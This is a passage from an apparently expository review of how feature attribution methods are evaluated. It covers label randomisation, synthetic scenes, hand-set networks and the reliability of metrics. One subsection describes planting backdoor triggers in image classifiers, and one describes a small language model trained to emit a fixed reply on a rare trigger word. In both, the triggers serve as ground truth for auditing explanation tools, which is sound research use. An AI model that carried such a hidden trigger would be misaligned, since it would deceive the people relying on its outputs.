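The plain gradient had very few false positives on either network, which confirms Yang and Kim's result on far more images. Grad-CAM had matched the gradient in Yang and Kim's results but had more false positives here. Li and colleagues single out ResNet-50 for this change, though the gap between the two methods is larger on VGG-16. CEBP had the most false positives on both networks despite having the best contrast ratio, so even two metrics built from the same models and the same pasted objects can rank the same method best and worst.

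The gradient's success also conflicts with its result on a removal test in the same study. On ordinary photographs, averaged over two datasets and both architectures, the gradient had the lowest insertion score of seven methods, 0.282, compared with 0.430 for Grad-CAM and 0.434 for RISE. It was also the least stable when the researchers disturbed the input slightly. Noisy scores may average out over a region as large as a dog, and the input dependence rate measures only the attribution over such a region, while insertion depends on the exact order of the pixels.

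Li and colleagues doubt that rankings from either version of the benchmark will hold on other datasets. They saw rankings change when they altered other settings, even with the same architecture and metric. They still regard the benchmark as a rigorous test for new methods, which seems a fair use of it. If a method repeatedly highlights the dog when explaining a scene model that hardly uses dogs, its developers have a fault to investigate, however the method ranks elsewhere.

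## Planting the right answer in data or models

Yang and Kim's pasted objects show which of two models should give an object the higher score, but not what either score should be. Other researchers have tried to get closer to an absolute answer by arranging the data or the network so that they know which features must matter. An evaluator can alter natural photographs or text, generate whole scenes by computer, train a network to react to a hidden trigger, or write the network's weights by hand. Each approach gives more control over what the model does than the one before, but the more controlled models tend to be less like the ones people want to explain.

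### Making a feature indispensable

Suppose a general hospital and a cancer centre both supply X-rays, and the cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images. A network trained on these X-rays could diagnose cancer from the timestamp or the tumours, so an evaluator who only adds timestamps to the cancer images still doesn't know what the network uses.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this fault in a 2020 benchmark. The benchmark gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and treated the background as the right answer. A network trained on those images was accurate with the background alone, but it was also accurate with the animal alone, so it didn't need the background. They make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's series of scene models, because a network could recognize the scenery and ignore the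 dog. The training didn't require those networks to use the dog, although some probably did, since they lost accuracy without it.

Zhou and colleagues force the issue by making the original features less useful. With two classes, the evaluator keeps each image's label with probability r and switches it otherwise. If r is 0.7, even a perfect recognizer of the original classes will match only 70 per cent of the new labels on average. More generally, a model that doesn't use the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

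p* = max(r, 1 − r)

The 1 − r term applies when r is below 0.5, because a model then does better by predicting the opposite of the original class. The evaluator then alters the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model that detects the watermark can classify every image correctly, and any model with an expected accuracy above p* must be using the watermark to some extent. When r is 0.5, the new labels are random, so all accuracy above 50 per cent comes from the watermark.

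A model could also exceed the limit by luck on a finite test set, with a probability given by the binomial distribution. With 200 test images and r at 0.5, a model that does not use the watermark has about a 0.3 per cent chance of classifying at least 60 per cent correctly, and practically no chance of reaching 95 per cent.

The absence of a watermark can be evidence too. If positive images have one at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may recognize the negative images by their empty top edge. The correct region therefore includes every place where any of the alterations could appear. The score is the share of the attribution that falls inside it:

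Attr% = sum of |φᵢ| inside the region / sum of |φᵢ| over the whole image

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with random labels and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, so almost all of the attribution should have been inside the altered region. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best of the five methods tested. When the altered region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP put an average of 69 per cent of the attribution there. A random map would have put 40 per cent there.

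Scores varied widely between the alterations, which the averages do not show. In the first version of the paper, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) report that SHAP scored 82 per cent for watermarks, which covered 31 per cent of the image, but only 47 per cent for blurring, which covered 36 per cent. LIME was the worst method overall, at 49 per cent. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

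The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A classifier reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using these articles. Its attention weights, which people sometimes read as attributions, gave the articles 8.6 per cent of the total, hardly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. Models that select a few words from a review and then classify it from those alone did much better, and most selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, and some of these models selected those articles too.

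The right answer is less clear when r is above 0.5, because the original features then help too. Zhou and colleagues turn to Shapley values, with the classifier's accuracy as the payoff to divide. For a perfect classifier, accuracy is 0.5 with no features, 1 with the planted feature, 1 with everything, and at most r with the original features alone. The planted feature's value is the average of what it adds first and what it adds second:

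½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] or more = ½ (1.5 − r) or more

Dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the planted feature at least 1.5 − r of the credit. If r is 0.8, for example, it should get at least 70 per cent. Many of the maps gave it less than this minimum. But the minimum is about accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas an attribution explains one output, so these shortfalls are weaker evidence against a method than the results with random labels.

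### Scenes made by computer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. Natural photographs, by contrast, contain many details that the evaluator didn't choose. A network receives a scene and a question about it, such as what colour a certain cube is. The question determines which object matters, so questions about different objects in the same scene should produce different attribution maps. The software that draws the scene also supplies the exact outline of every object. The evaluation doesn't require removing pixels or retraining, so it tests the original network on the kind of images it was trained on.

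The two metrics are mass accuracy, the share of the attribution inside the relevant object, and rank accuracy. For an object of K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. Neither metric requires the evaluator to choose a cutoff. The table shows averages for simple questions about a single object. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the units at each layer in proportion to their contributions.

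| Method | Mass, all objects | Mass, large objects | Rank, all objects | Rank, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

These results clash with the test that randomizes a network's weights, in which Grad-CAM did well and guided backpropagation failed. Edge tracing can't fully explain guided backpropagation's success here. The method put 72 per cent of its attribution on objects overall and 58 per cent on the one object in question, although each scene contained three to ten objects. An edge detector would have spread its scores over all the objects. Object size partly explains Grad-CAM's failure, since Grad-CAM matched the gradient's rank accuracy on large objects.

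Scores also depended on each method's settings, even when the right answer was known. Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and ten ways of combining the scores for an image's colour channels, and reported whichever did best on the benchmark. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 on mass accuracy with the average colour as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black image. Someone explaining an ordinary classifier can't tune a method this way because they don't have the right answer to compare against.

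The outlines can also miss relevant pixels, because a network might infer an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the outline. As a check, Arras and colleagues looked only at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and the scores of the best three methods rose by no more than 0.02. This suggests that shadows matter little, but the check is partly circular because it relies on the attribution methods under test to show which pixels the network uses. For complex questions, such as how many objects are to the left of a cube, they found no unique way to define the relevant objects, so they tried three definitions. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same across all three.

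Computer-generated scenes also allow a cleaner removal test. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) invented 50 bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove a beak, they draw the bird again without one. The training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that still fits, so the network is already familiar with incomplete birds. This deals with the main objection to covering pixels, and the evaluation doesn't require training a second network.

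One metric from Hesse and colleagues removes each part in turn, records the drop in the class's score, and correlates these drops with the attribution of each part. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks here because removing parts one at a time treats the network as if it processed each one separately. This fails when parts are redundant, as with the max function. Another of their metrics handles this case by listing every set of parts that would identify the species and comparing the explanation with the set it matches best.

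Across 24 combinations of methods and networks, the explanations often identified important areas well but consistently ranked the parts poorly by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be at fault, or that one score per feature may be too simple to describe a network. Their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that someone trains into a network by adding a trigger, such as a small pattern, to some of the training images and changing their labels to a target class. The network still classifies clean images normally but predicts the target class when the trigger is present. It can therefore also use ordinary features, unlike the bird classifiers trained on random labels.

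*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents BackX, a benchmark in which the evaluator has every test image both with and without the trigger. After an attribution method explains why the network predicted the target class, the evaluator replaces the highest-scoring pixels with those at the same positions in the clean image. If the method has found the trigger, the network should stop predicting the target class. The score is how often the network still predicts it, so lower is better. A second metric, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the pixels with the highest attributions.

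This gives the evaluator a principled replacement value, because it is sensible to learn what the trigger did by comparing the image with the original. The original pixels also contain no information about the target class, so the shape of the replaced area is less likely to leak the answer. A partly erased trigger may still be new to the network. Peiyu Yang and colleagues accept that this problem remains but argue that it is small.

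Peiyu Yang and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. Here too, settings changed the results. Methods based on plain gradients did better with absolute values than with signed scores. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better when explaining probabilities, while Integrated Gradients and similar methods did better with logits. They therefore chose settings separately for each family of methods. With these settings, the Grad-CAM family generally did worst, but the best family depended on the dataset. Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier to locate, unlike SHAP's results with watermarks.

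### Asking people to find the trigger

Planted triggers also let people back into the evaluation without asking for their opinions. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects already in the photographs. For example, a fork would make the network predict "cicada".

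They then showed 1,000 people images from tools meant to reveal the triggers and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A hundred people saw the results of each of nine tools, and another hundred saw all nine together. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none was generally successful for the visual styles. The people who saw all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

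This design avoids a weakness of Nguyen and colleagues' study, where people could judge a label by recognizing the animal themselves. Knowing what a cicada looks like doesn't help anyone guess that the trigger is a fork. But the evaluator still affects the difficulty by choosing which wrong answers to include, and an auditor of a real network has no list of answers to choose from.

The participants behind these success rates saw the output of feature synthesis tools rather than attribution maps. Feature synthesis tools construct an image from scratch to produce a chosen model output. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution tools without participants. They gave each tool images that contained a patch trigger and measured the correlation between its map and the patch's location. Most of the tools did little or no better than an edge detector. This result is more damaging than a low human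 success rate because the tools were given images containing the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger might not have.

The triggers also varied in strength. In validation images, the patches produced the target class 92 to 98 per cent of the time, but the ordinary objects only 31 to 43 per cent. An evaluator should therefore check that the trigger changed an image's output before grading the explanation of that image.

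### Networks written by hand

When a network has learned from data, the evaluator has to infer what it does from its accuracy and responses. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) remove this uncertainty in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one small piece of a program.

On the simplest network, a weighted sum, every method was almost exactly right. In another network, a value of zero changes the output, as when a heart rate of zero means that the heart has stopped. Gradient times input always gives a feature with a value of zero a score of zero, and its mean squared error was 11.9, compared with 0.000 for Integrated Gradients. In the tests, a widely used software library's version of DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through the network, also gave large scores to features that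 couldn't affect the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues changed the calculation to follow the original DeepLIFT paper, and the error fell from 62.9 to zero.

As with max, however, knowing the function completely doesn't determine how to divide the credit among its features. For example, one function takes a number x and a switch c, and outputs x when c is 0 and 3x when c is 1. At x = 1 and c = 1 the output is 3, and both features have a replacement value of 0.

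| Way of dividing the credit | Score for x | Score for c |
|---|---|---|
| Replace x, then c | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Replace c, then x | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 |

For networks of this kind, Lee and colleagues define the right answer as the one in the first row, so an exact Shapley explanation would count as an error. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.000 on these networks and sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073, a gap at least partly due to this definition. For another set of networks, in which one feature cancels another, they replace the cancelling feature first, as in the second row. For logical AND and OR, they divide the credit equally among the inputs that would have to change to reverse the output. Lee and colleagues chose these rules, though each is defensible.

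### Features that cancel noise

Many planted tests assume that a feature with no information about the label should get no attribution. This can be wrong even for a model that makes perfect predictions. Let s be the quantity to predict and d an unrelated disturbance, and suppose that the model receives

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal s exactly, because the subtraction cancels the disturbance that both features contain. The model needs x₂ even though x₂ alone contains no information about s, which makes it a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show that the weights, 1 and −1, make the two features look equally important although only x₁ contains the signal.

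If s is 2 and d is 3, the input is (5, 3) and the output is 2. Gradient times input gives scores of (5, −3), as do Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline. An evaluator who planted the signal in x₁ would count the −3 as a false positive. But replacing x₂ with zero changes the output from 2 to 5, so a score of zero for x₂ would misdescribe the model.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats attribution to suppressors as a serious problem because it prevents people from using the scores to find features associated with the target. Changing x₂ in the real world would not change s, so a scientist looking for causes could waste time on it. This is a good reason not to read attributions as discoveries about the world, but a weaker reason to call them unfaithful, since someone responsible for the model would want to know that a faulty sensor for x₂ would ruin its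 predictions. Anyone using test data built around such variables, as in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), therefore has to decide first whether the explanation should describe the data or the model.

The altered bird photographs may have the same structure. A network could detect that part of a photograph has been brightened by comparing it with its surroundings. The brightness inside the region is the original brightness plus the planted change, like x₁, and the surroundings help estimate the original brightness, like x₂. Some attribution outside the region could then be faithful, and a target of 100 per cent would be too strict. This argument is less convincing for watermarks, which a network can recognize without using the rest of the image. For watermarks, the five methods still put only 56 per cent of the attribution in the right region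 on average.

### From planted features to natural ones

A method that finds planted features may still fail on the features that networks learn from ordinary data. For example, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a certain rare word. They made two versions, and both gave the reply every time in testing. The first kept the original model's ability at school mathematics, with about 50 per cent of answers correct, while the second was trained more aggressively and fell to 8 per cent. Two attribution methods scored much higher on the second version, although it was less like an ordinary model. On a scale where higher scores mean that more of the attribution is on the rare word, removing one token at a time scored 1.00 for the second version and 0.08 for the first, while LIME scored 0.37 and 0.02.

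Handwritten networks can also be harder to explain than trained ones. When one feature cancelled another, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the handwritten networks and 0.060 on networks trained for the same task. Lee and colleagues suspect that the trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradients were less likely to vanish.

Hesse and colleagues found that adding real backgrounds and textured parts to their artificial birds left their results largely unaffected, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. This doesn't show that the results would hold for natural photographs, where backgrounds often help to predict the label. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well, but they defend the artificial test on the grounds that existing methods still struggle to explain even networks trained on such simple data.

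This is a strong argument when the right answer is secure. If a method can't find a watermark that accounts for nearly all of a network's accuracy, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown and weaker artefact in X-rays. A bad score means less when it depends on a disputed way of dividing credit, as with the switch c. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which probably makes the triggers easier to find than real faults, but they doubt that failing their test is strong evidence that a tool has no value.

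Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers run such a test before explaining a real model, by training another model that has to use a known feature and checking whether their chosen method finds it. A hospital could do this by adding a timestamp to its own X-rays. If the method missed the timestamp, the hospital could rule it out before relying on it to find artefacts that nobody planted.

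## Testing whether the metrics themselves are reliable

If a hospital picks an attribution method for its good deletion score and the metric is faulty, it may reject a better method and never find out. The most direct test of a metric is to score attributions of known quality, but the quality of a trained network's attributions is usually unknown, which is why the metric is needed. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this the Challenge of Unverifiability, because a score can't be verified if the explanation it is calculated from can't be. Planted features avoid the problem, but only for models that researchers have altered or built for the purpose.

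Psychologists have a similar difficulty with tests of intelligence or personality. They distinguish validity, whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, from reliability, whether its results are consistent. A bathroom scale that reads five kilograms too high every morning is reliable but not valid. Researchers can check reliability without knowing the correct answers, so they can do it for any metric and any model.

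### Agreement between images, methods and metrics

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2019) borrows three kinds of reliability from psychology. In its analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, each attribution method is a test, and each image is an examiner.

- Inter-rater reliability is high if different images lead to the same ranking of attribution methods.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the images that score well with one method also score well with the others.
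- Internal consistency is high if different metrics give similar verdicts on the maps from one method.

They measured the last two with Spearman's rank correlation and the first with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are random, and negative if they disagree more than expected by chance.

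An invented example shows why the average score isn't enough. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Method A clearly has the best average score, but only because of image 1. Method C beats it on the other three images. Alpha is calculated here from each method's rank on each image, from 1 to 3, instead of its score. The squared difference between a method's ranks on two images averages 1.67 over all such pairs, compared with 1.45 for any two of the twelve ranks in the table, so alpha is 1 − 1.67/1.45, or about −0.15. There is therefore little reason to expect that A will be the best method for explaining a fifth image.

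Tomsett and colleagues used a network that classified 86 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and computed the metrics on all 10,000 of those images. They compared the size of the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores), with an edge detector as a baseline. Two of their metrics removed up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels, one starting with the most important and the other with the least important. The third replaced single pixels and correlated the drop in output with each pixel's attribution. These are the values of alpha without the edge detector:

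| Metric | Pixels replaced with the average colour | Pixels replaced with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because results for the edge detector were more consistent across images than results for the real methods.

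These values are low, but a low alpha doesn't prove that a metric is faulty. If method A really explains image 1 well and the other images badly, a perfect metric would produce the invented table above. Tomsett and colleagues argue that a valid metric must be reliable, but that applies to repeated measurements of the same thing, and scores for two images measure different explanations. The low values do show that a method's average score over many images is a poor guide to how well it will explain the next one.

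Inter-method reliability is even harder to interpret. The average correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67 for removing the most important pixels first, but only 0.13 to 0.18 for removing single pixels. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses this test, justifies it by arguing that the model is the same for every method. But the model's output may fall more easily on some images, whichever pixels the evaluator removes. Every method would then score well on those images, and the metric would look reliable while measuring a property of the image.

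The correlations between metrics suggest that this happened. Scores for the two removal orders correlated at 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. If a map is good, the network's output should drop a lot when the most important pixels are removed first and only a little when the least important are removed first, so the correlation should be negative if both metrics track map quality. Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing either score. They also observe that frog images scored better than other classes in one order and worse in the other, as expected if the network's output on frogs falls easily. Edin and colleagues' normalization compares each score with the best and worst possible for that input, which should remove much of this effect.

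Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as proof that metrics generally are. They recommend repeating the checks for each new model and dataset.

### Checking a metric against a known requirement

Measuring agreement can't tell an evaluator which of two conflicting metrics to believe. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give an example from a film review. Of four explanations of the same prediction, the one from LIME was the best according to one metric and the worst according to another. They propose choosing between metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric F ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

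D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Chan and colleagues apply this definition without ground-truth attributions by using random scores for v and the output of a real attribution method for u, which is very likely to be more faithful. If the probability that u is not more faithful is at most ε, the resulting error in D(F) is also at most ε. They generated 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models, the transformer BERT and a small convolutional network.

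| Metric | BERT, % | Convolutional network, % | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (adding words back, least important first) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the predicted class changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

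The last metric scores far below the 50 per cent expected by chance because ties count as failures. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually get the same score. The metric is therefore mostly uninformative rather than wrong.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do best for the computation they need, but they still fail about a quarter of the time at the easy task of telling a real explanation from random numbers. The test may also favour metrics that resemble the attribution methods in it. For example, one of those methods scores each word by how much the output drops when that word is removed, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Wang and Wang found that a random ranking beat Grad-CAM in a removal test, but they could blame the metric only by assuming that Grad-CAM was more faithful than random numbers.

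*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used diagnosticity to assess modified versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The modifications raised average diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 and from 0.349 to 0.462, but the best attribution method still depended on which metric was used. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) relies less on the assumption that real methods are more faithful. It edits the model to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations, and extends the test to explanations written in ordinary language.

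The framework by Hedström and colleagues, called MetaQuantus, checks how a metric responds to changes in the image or the network's weights. A minor change, such as adding noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel, leaves the predicted class the same. A disruptive change, such as adding much stronger noise, alters it. A good metric should have four properties, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Its scores stay similar after a minor change.
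- Its scores shift after a disruptive change.
- Its ranking of attribution methods stays the same after a minor change.
- Its scores get worse after a disruptive change.

The table gives results for ImageNet, averaged over changes to the image and changes to the weights. The last two rows show fake metrics that Hedström and colleagues built to check the framework. One always returns the same scores and the other returns random numbers.

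| Metric | Similar scores | Shifted scores | Same ranking | Worse scores | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (a removal test) | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Weight randomization | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Fake: constant | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
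| Fake: random | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness correlation scores lower overall than a metric that ignores its input. Like sensitivity-n, it correlates the total attribution of random sets of features with the drop in output when the evaluator replaces them. After a change too small to see, its ranking of attribution methods matched the original about as closely as a random ranking would. With three methods, as here, the share that kept their position was 0.34, where chance is a third. With six methods on MNIST, it was 0.19, where chance is 0.17. The metric picks its sets at random, and Hedström and colleagues also used random replacement values, so the ranking might well change if someone ran the metric twice on the same image.

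The pointing game has the opposite problem. Its ranking is stable, but its scores rarely get worse when the image or network is badly disrupted. Hedström and colleagues suggest this is because a large object box is easy to hit even with a poor map.

The overall score is hard to interpret, and the individual columns are more useful. "Similar scores" is an average p-value from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test of whether the scores changed. If the scores differ only by chance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so a good metric with some randomness will get about 0.5, and only one that barely responds to anything will get close to 1. A minor change can also alter how the network uses its features without altering the predicted class, and a valid metric might then correctly give a different result.

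Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, object that such tests assume the requirements they judge metrics against. They instead tested four metrics on decision trees, whose predictions can be traced through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. For each image, they marked the pixels on the path through the tree as important and weighted them by how well each question had separated the training data. They treated this as a perfect explanation, but even the best metric deviated by 30 per cent from the value they expected for one.

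This evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the metrics are too unreliable for real use. The tree shows exactly which pixels it used, but not how to divide the credit among them. How well a question separated the training data can differ from how much its answer affects one output. As with the max function, knowing the model completely doesn't determine a single correct list of scores, so the 30 per cent may partly measure a difference between two definitions of importance.

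### Requirements across equally accurate models

Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering. Testers who don't know a program's correct output check a relation that should hold between several outputs, for example that reversing a route doesn't change its length. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this approach to explanations. Unlike the previous tests, this one grades attribution methods without a separate metric.

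The researchers trained 85 models to predict house prices in California and another 85 to predict wine quality. They kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. Such a group of similarly accurate models is called a Rashomon set. The table shows how often SHAP and LIME broke each of five requirements.

| Requirement | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
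|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature affects the output more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Changing features with scores near zero has little effect on the output or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
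| Changing the top two features affects the output in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third row is the most interesting because checking it requires more than one model. When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, the models' sensitivities usually did not differ as the explanations implied. LIME avoided most such cases because it ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. One feature may really dominate, or LIME may hide differences between models. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open.

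The requirements also favour a particular meaning of attribution. For example, for f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.2, 0.8), with a baseline of zero, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (0.4, 0.8), which sum to the output of 1.2. Adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.2, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by 0.1. The attribution therefore breaks the first and last requirements, even though it correctly describes how much each feature contributed. The plain gradient, (2, 1), passes both. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. Their tests used only 50 inputs per dataset, and changing one feature at a time can create houses and wines with unrealistic combinations of features.

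### Noise or different properties

Metrics that disagree might be noisy measurements of the same property, in which case more images or more random samples would bring their results closer together. If they measure different properties, more data would make the disagreement clearer.

Psychologists use a formula that helps to separate these explanations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

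Here r₁ and r₂ are each metric's correlation with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.5, two metrics that measure exactly the same property will have an observed correlation of only 0.5. An evaluator can estimate r₁ and r₂ by running each metric twice with different random samples. If r₁ and r₂ are both high but the metrics still disagree, noise is not the reason.

Tomsett and colleagues didn't run this check, but their results allow a rough comparison. Removing the most important pixels first gave fairly similar scores whether those pixels were replaced with average or random colours, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. The correlations between these scores and the single-pixel metric were only 0.00 to 0.34. Noise in the removal test can't account for such a large gap, but noise in the single-pixel metric might, because that metric used only 100 pixels per image.

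The evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise is stronger for the two orders of removal. With average-colour replacement, gradient times input was the best method when the most important pixels were removed first and the worst when the least important were removed first. These averages cover 10,000 images and have very narrow confidence intervals, so chance can't explain the reversal. Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. Edge-like maps give low scores to flat areas of colour, and replacing a flat area with the average colour removes little information, so these maps do well when the least important pixels are removed first. SHAP and gradient times input give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and the least-important-first test removes those pixels before the ones with scores near zero.

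Neither cause has much to do with faithfulness, so the "different properties" can include some that nobody wanted to measure. Rong and colleagues filled in the missing pixels more realistically on CIFAR-10, and the two orders agreed much better, which suggests that much of the disagreement there came from how the pixels were replaced. On photographs of food, however, more realistic filling increased agreement when they retrained the network and reduced it when they did not. Some disagreement is also legitimate, because a feature can be sufficient for an output without being necessary. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that the word "faithfulness" does not specify which of several properties a metric should measure.

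Recent comparisons suggest that faithfulness metrics disagree partly because they measure different properties and partly because of their settings or sampling noise. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, five removal-based metrics ranked methods similarly, with strong correlations, while infidelity had no correlation with the other faithfulness metrics. This suggests that the metrics measure at least two properties. But sensitivity-n had correlations of only 0.5 to 0.65 with the others, even though its formula is almost the same as that of faithfulness correlation, one of the five. Settings or sampling noise probably explain that gap. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a small model and tests how well it predicts the original model's output on new data. The resulting rankings had almost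 the same correlation with faithfulness correlation (0.45) as with infidelity (0.43), so infidelity isn't always the metric that disagrees with the rest.

Hedström and colleagues report that metrics of the same kind resemble each other more than metrics of different kinds. They correlated each metric's four reliability scores, not its evaluations of attribution methods. Two metrics could be equally stable and still rank the methods in opposite orders, so this finding does not necessarily contradict Tomsett and colleagues, or Gevaert and colleagues, who found low correlations across eight datasets.

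### Why agreement does not establish validity

A metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Wang and Wang trained a simple linear model to recognize handwritten digits, so they knew exactly how much each pixel contributed to each class score. They then changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every class score. Because this raised all the scores equally, the model's accuracy stayed at 79.51 per cent. The explanation was exact before and after the change, but its pointing game score fell from 100 per cent to 0 because the top left corner lies outside the box around the digit. The metric was wrong in the same way on every image, so a test of inter-rater reliability would not have found the fault.

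Robustness metrics, which check whether an explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly, can also measure the wrong thing. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added noise of at most 0.05 to an image's pixels, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent, although the copies still looked much like the original. If the explanation changes too, it may be correctly describing a fragile network. Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare explanations only between similar images that the network also gives similar class scores.

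Agreement between two metrics is weak evidence that they are reliable if they share an assumption. Ten deletion tests that all replace features with zero could agree perfectly and still mislead someone who wanted to know how an input differs from a typical one. The five metrics that agreed in *DocXEval* also work by removing features, so their agreement may partly reflect that shared method.

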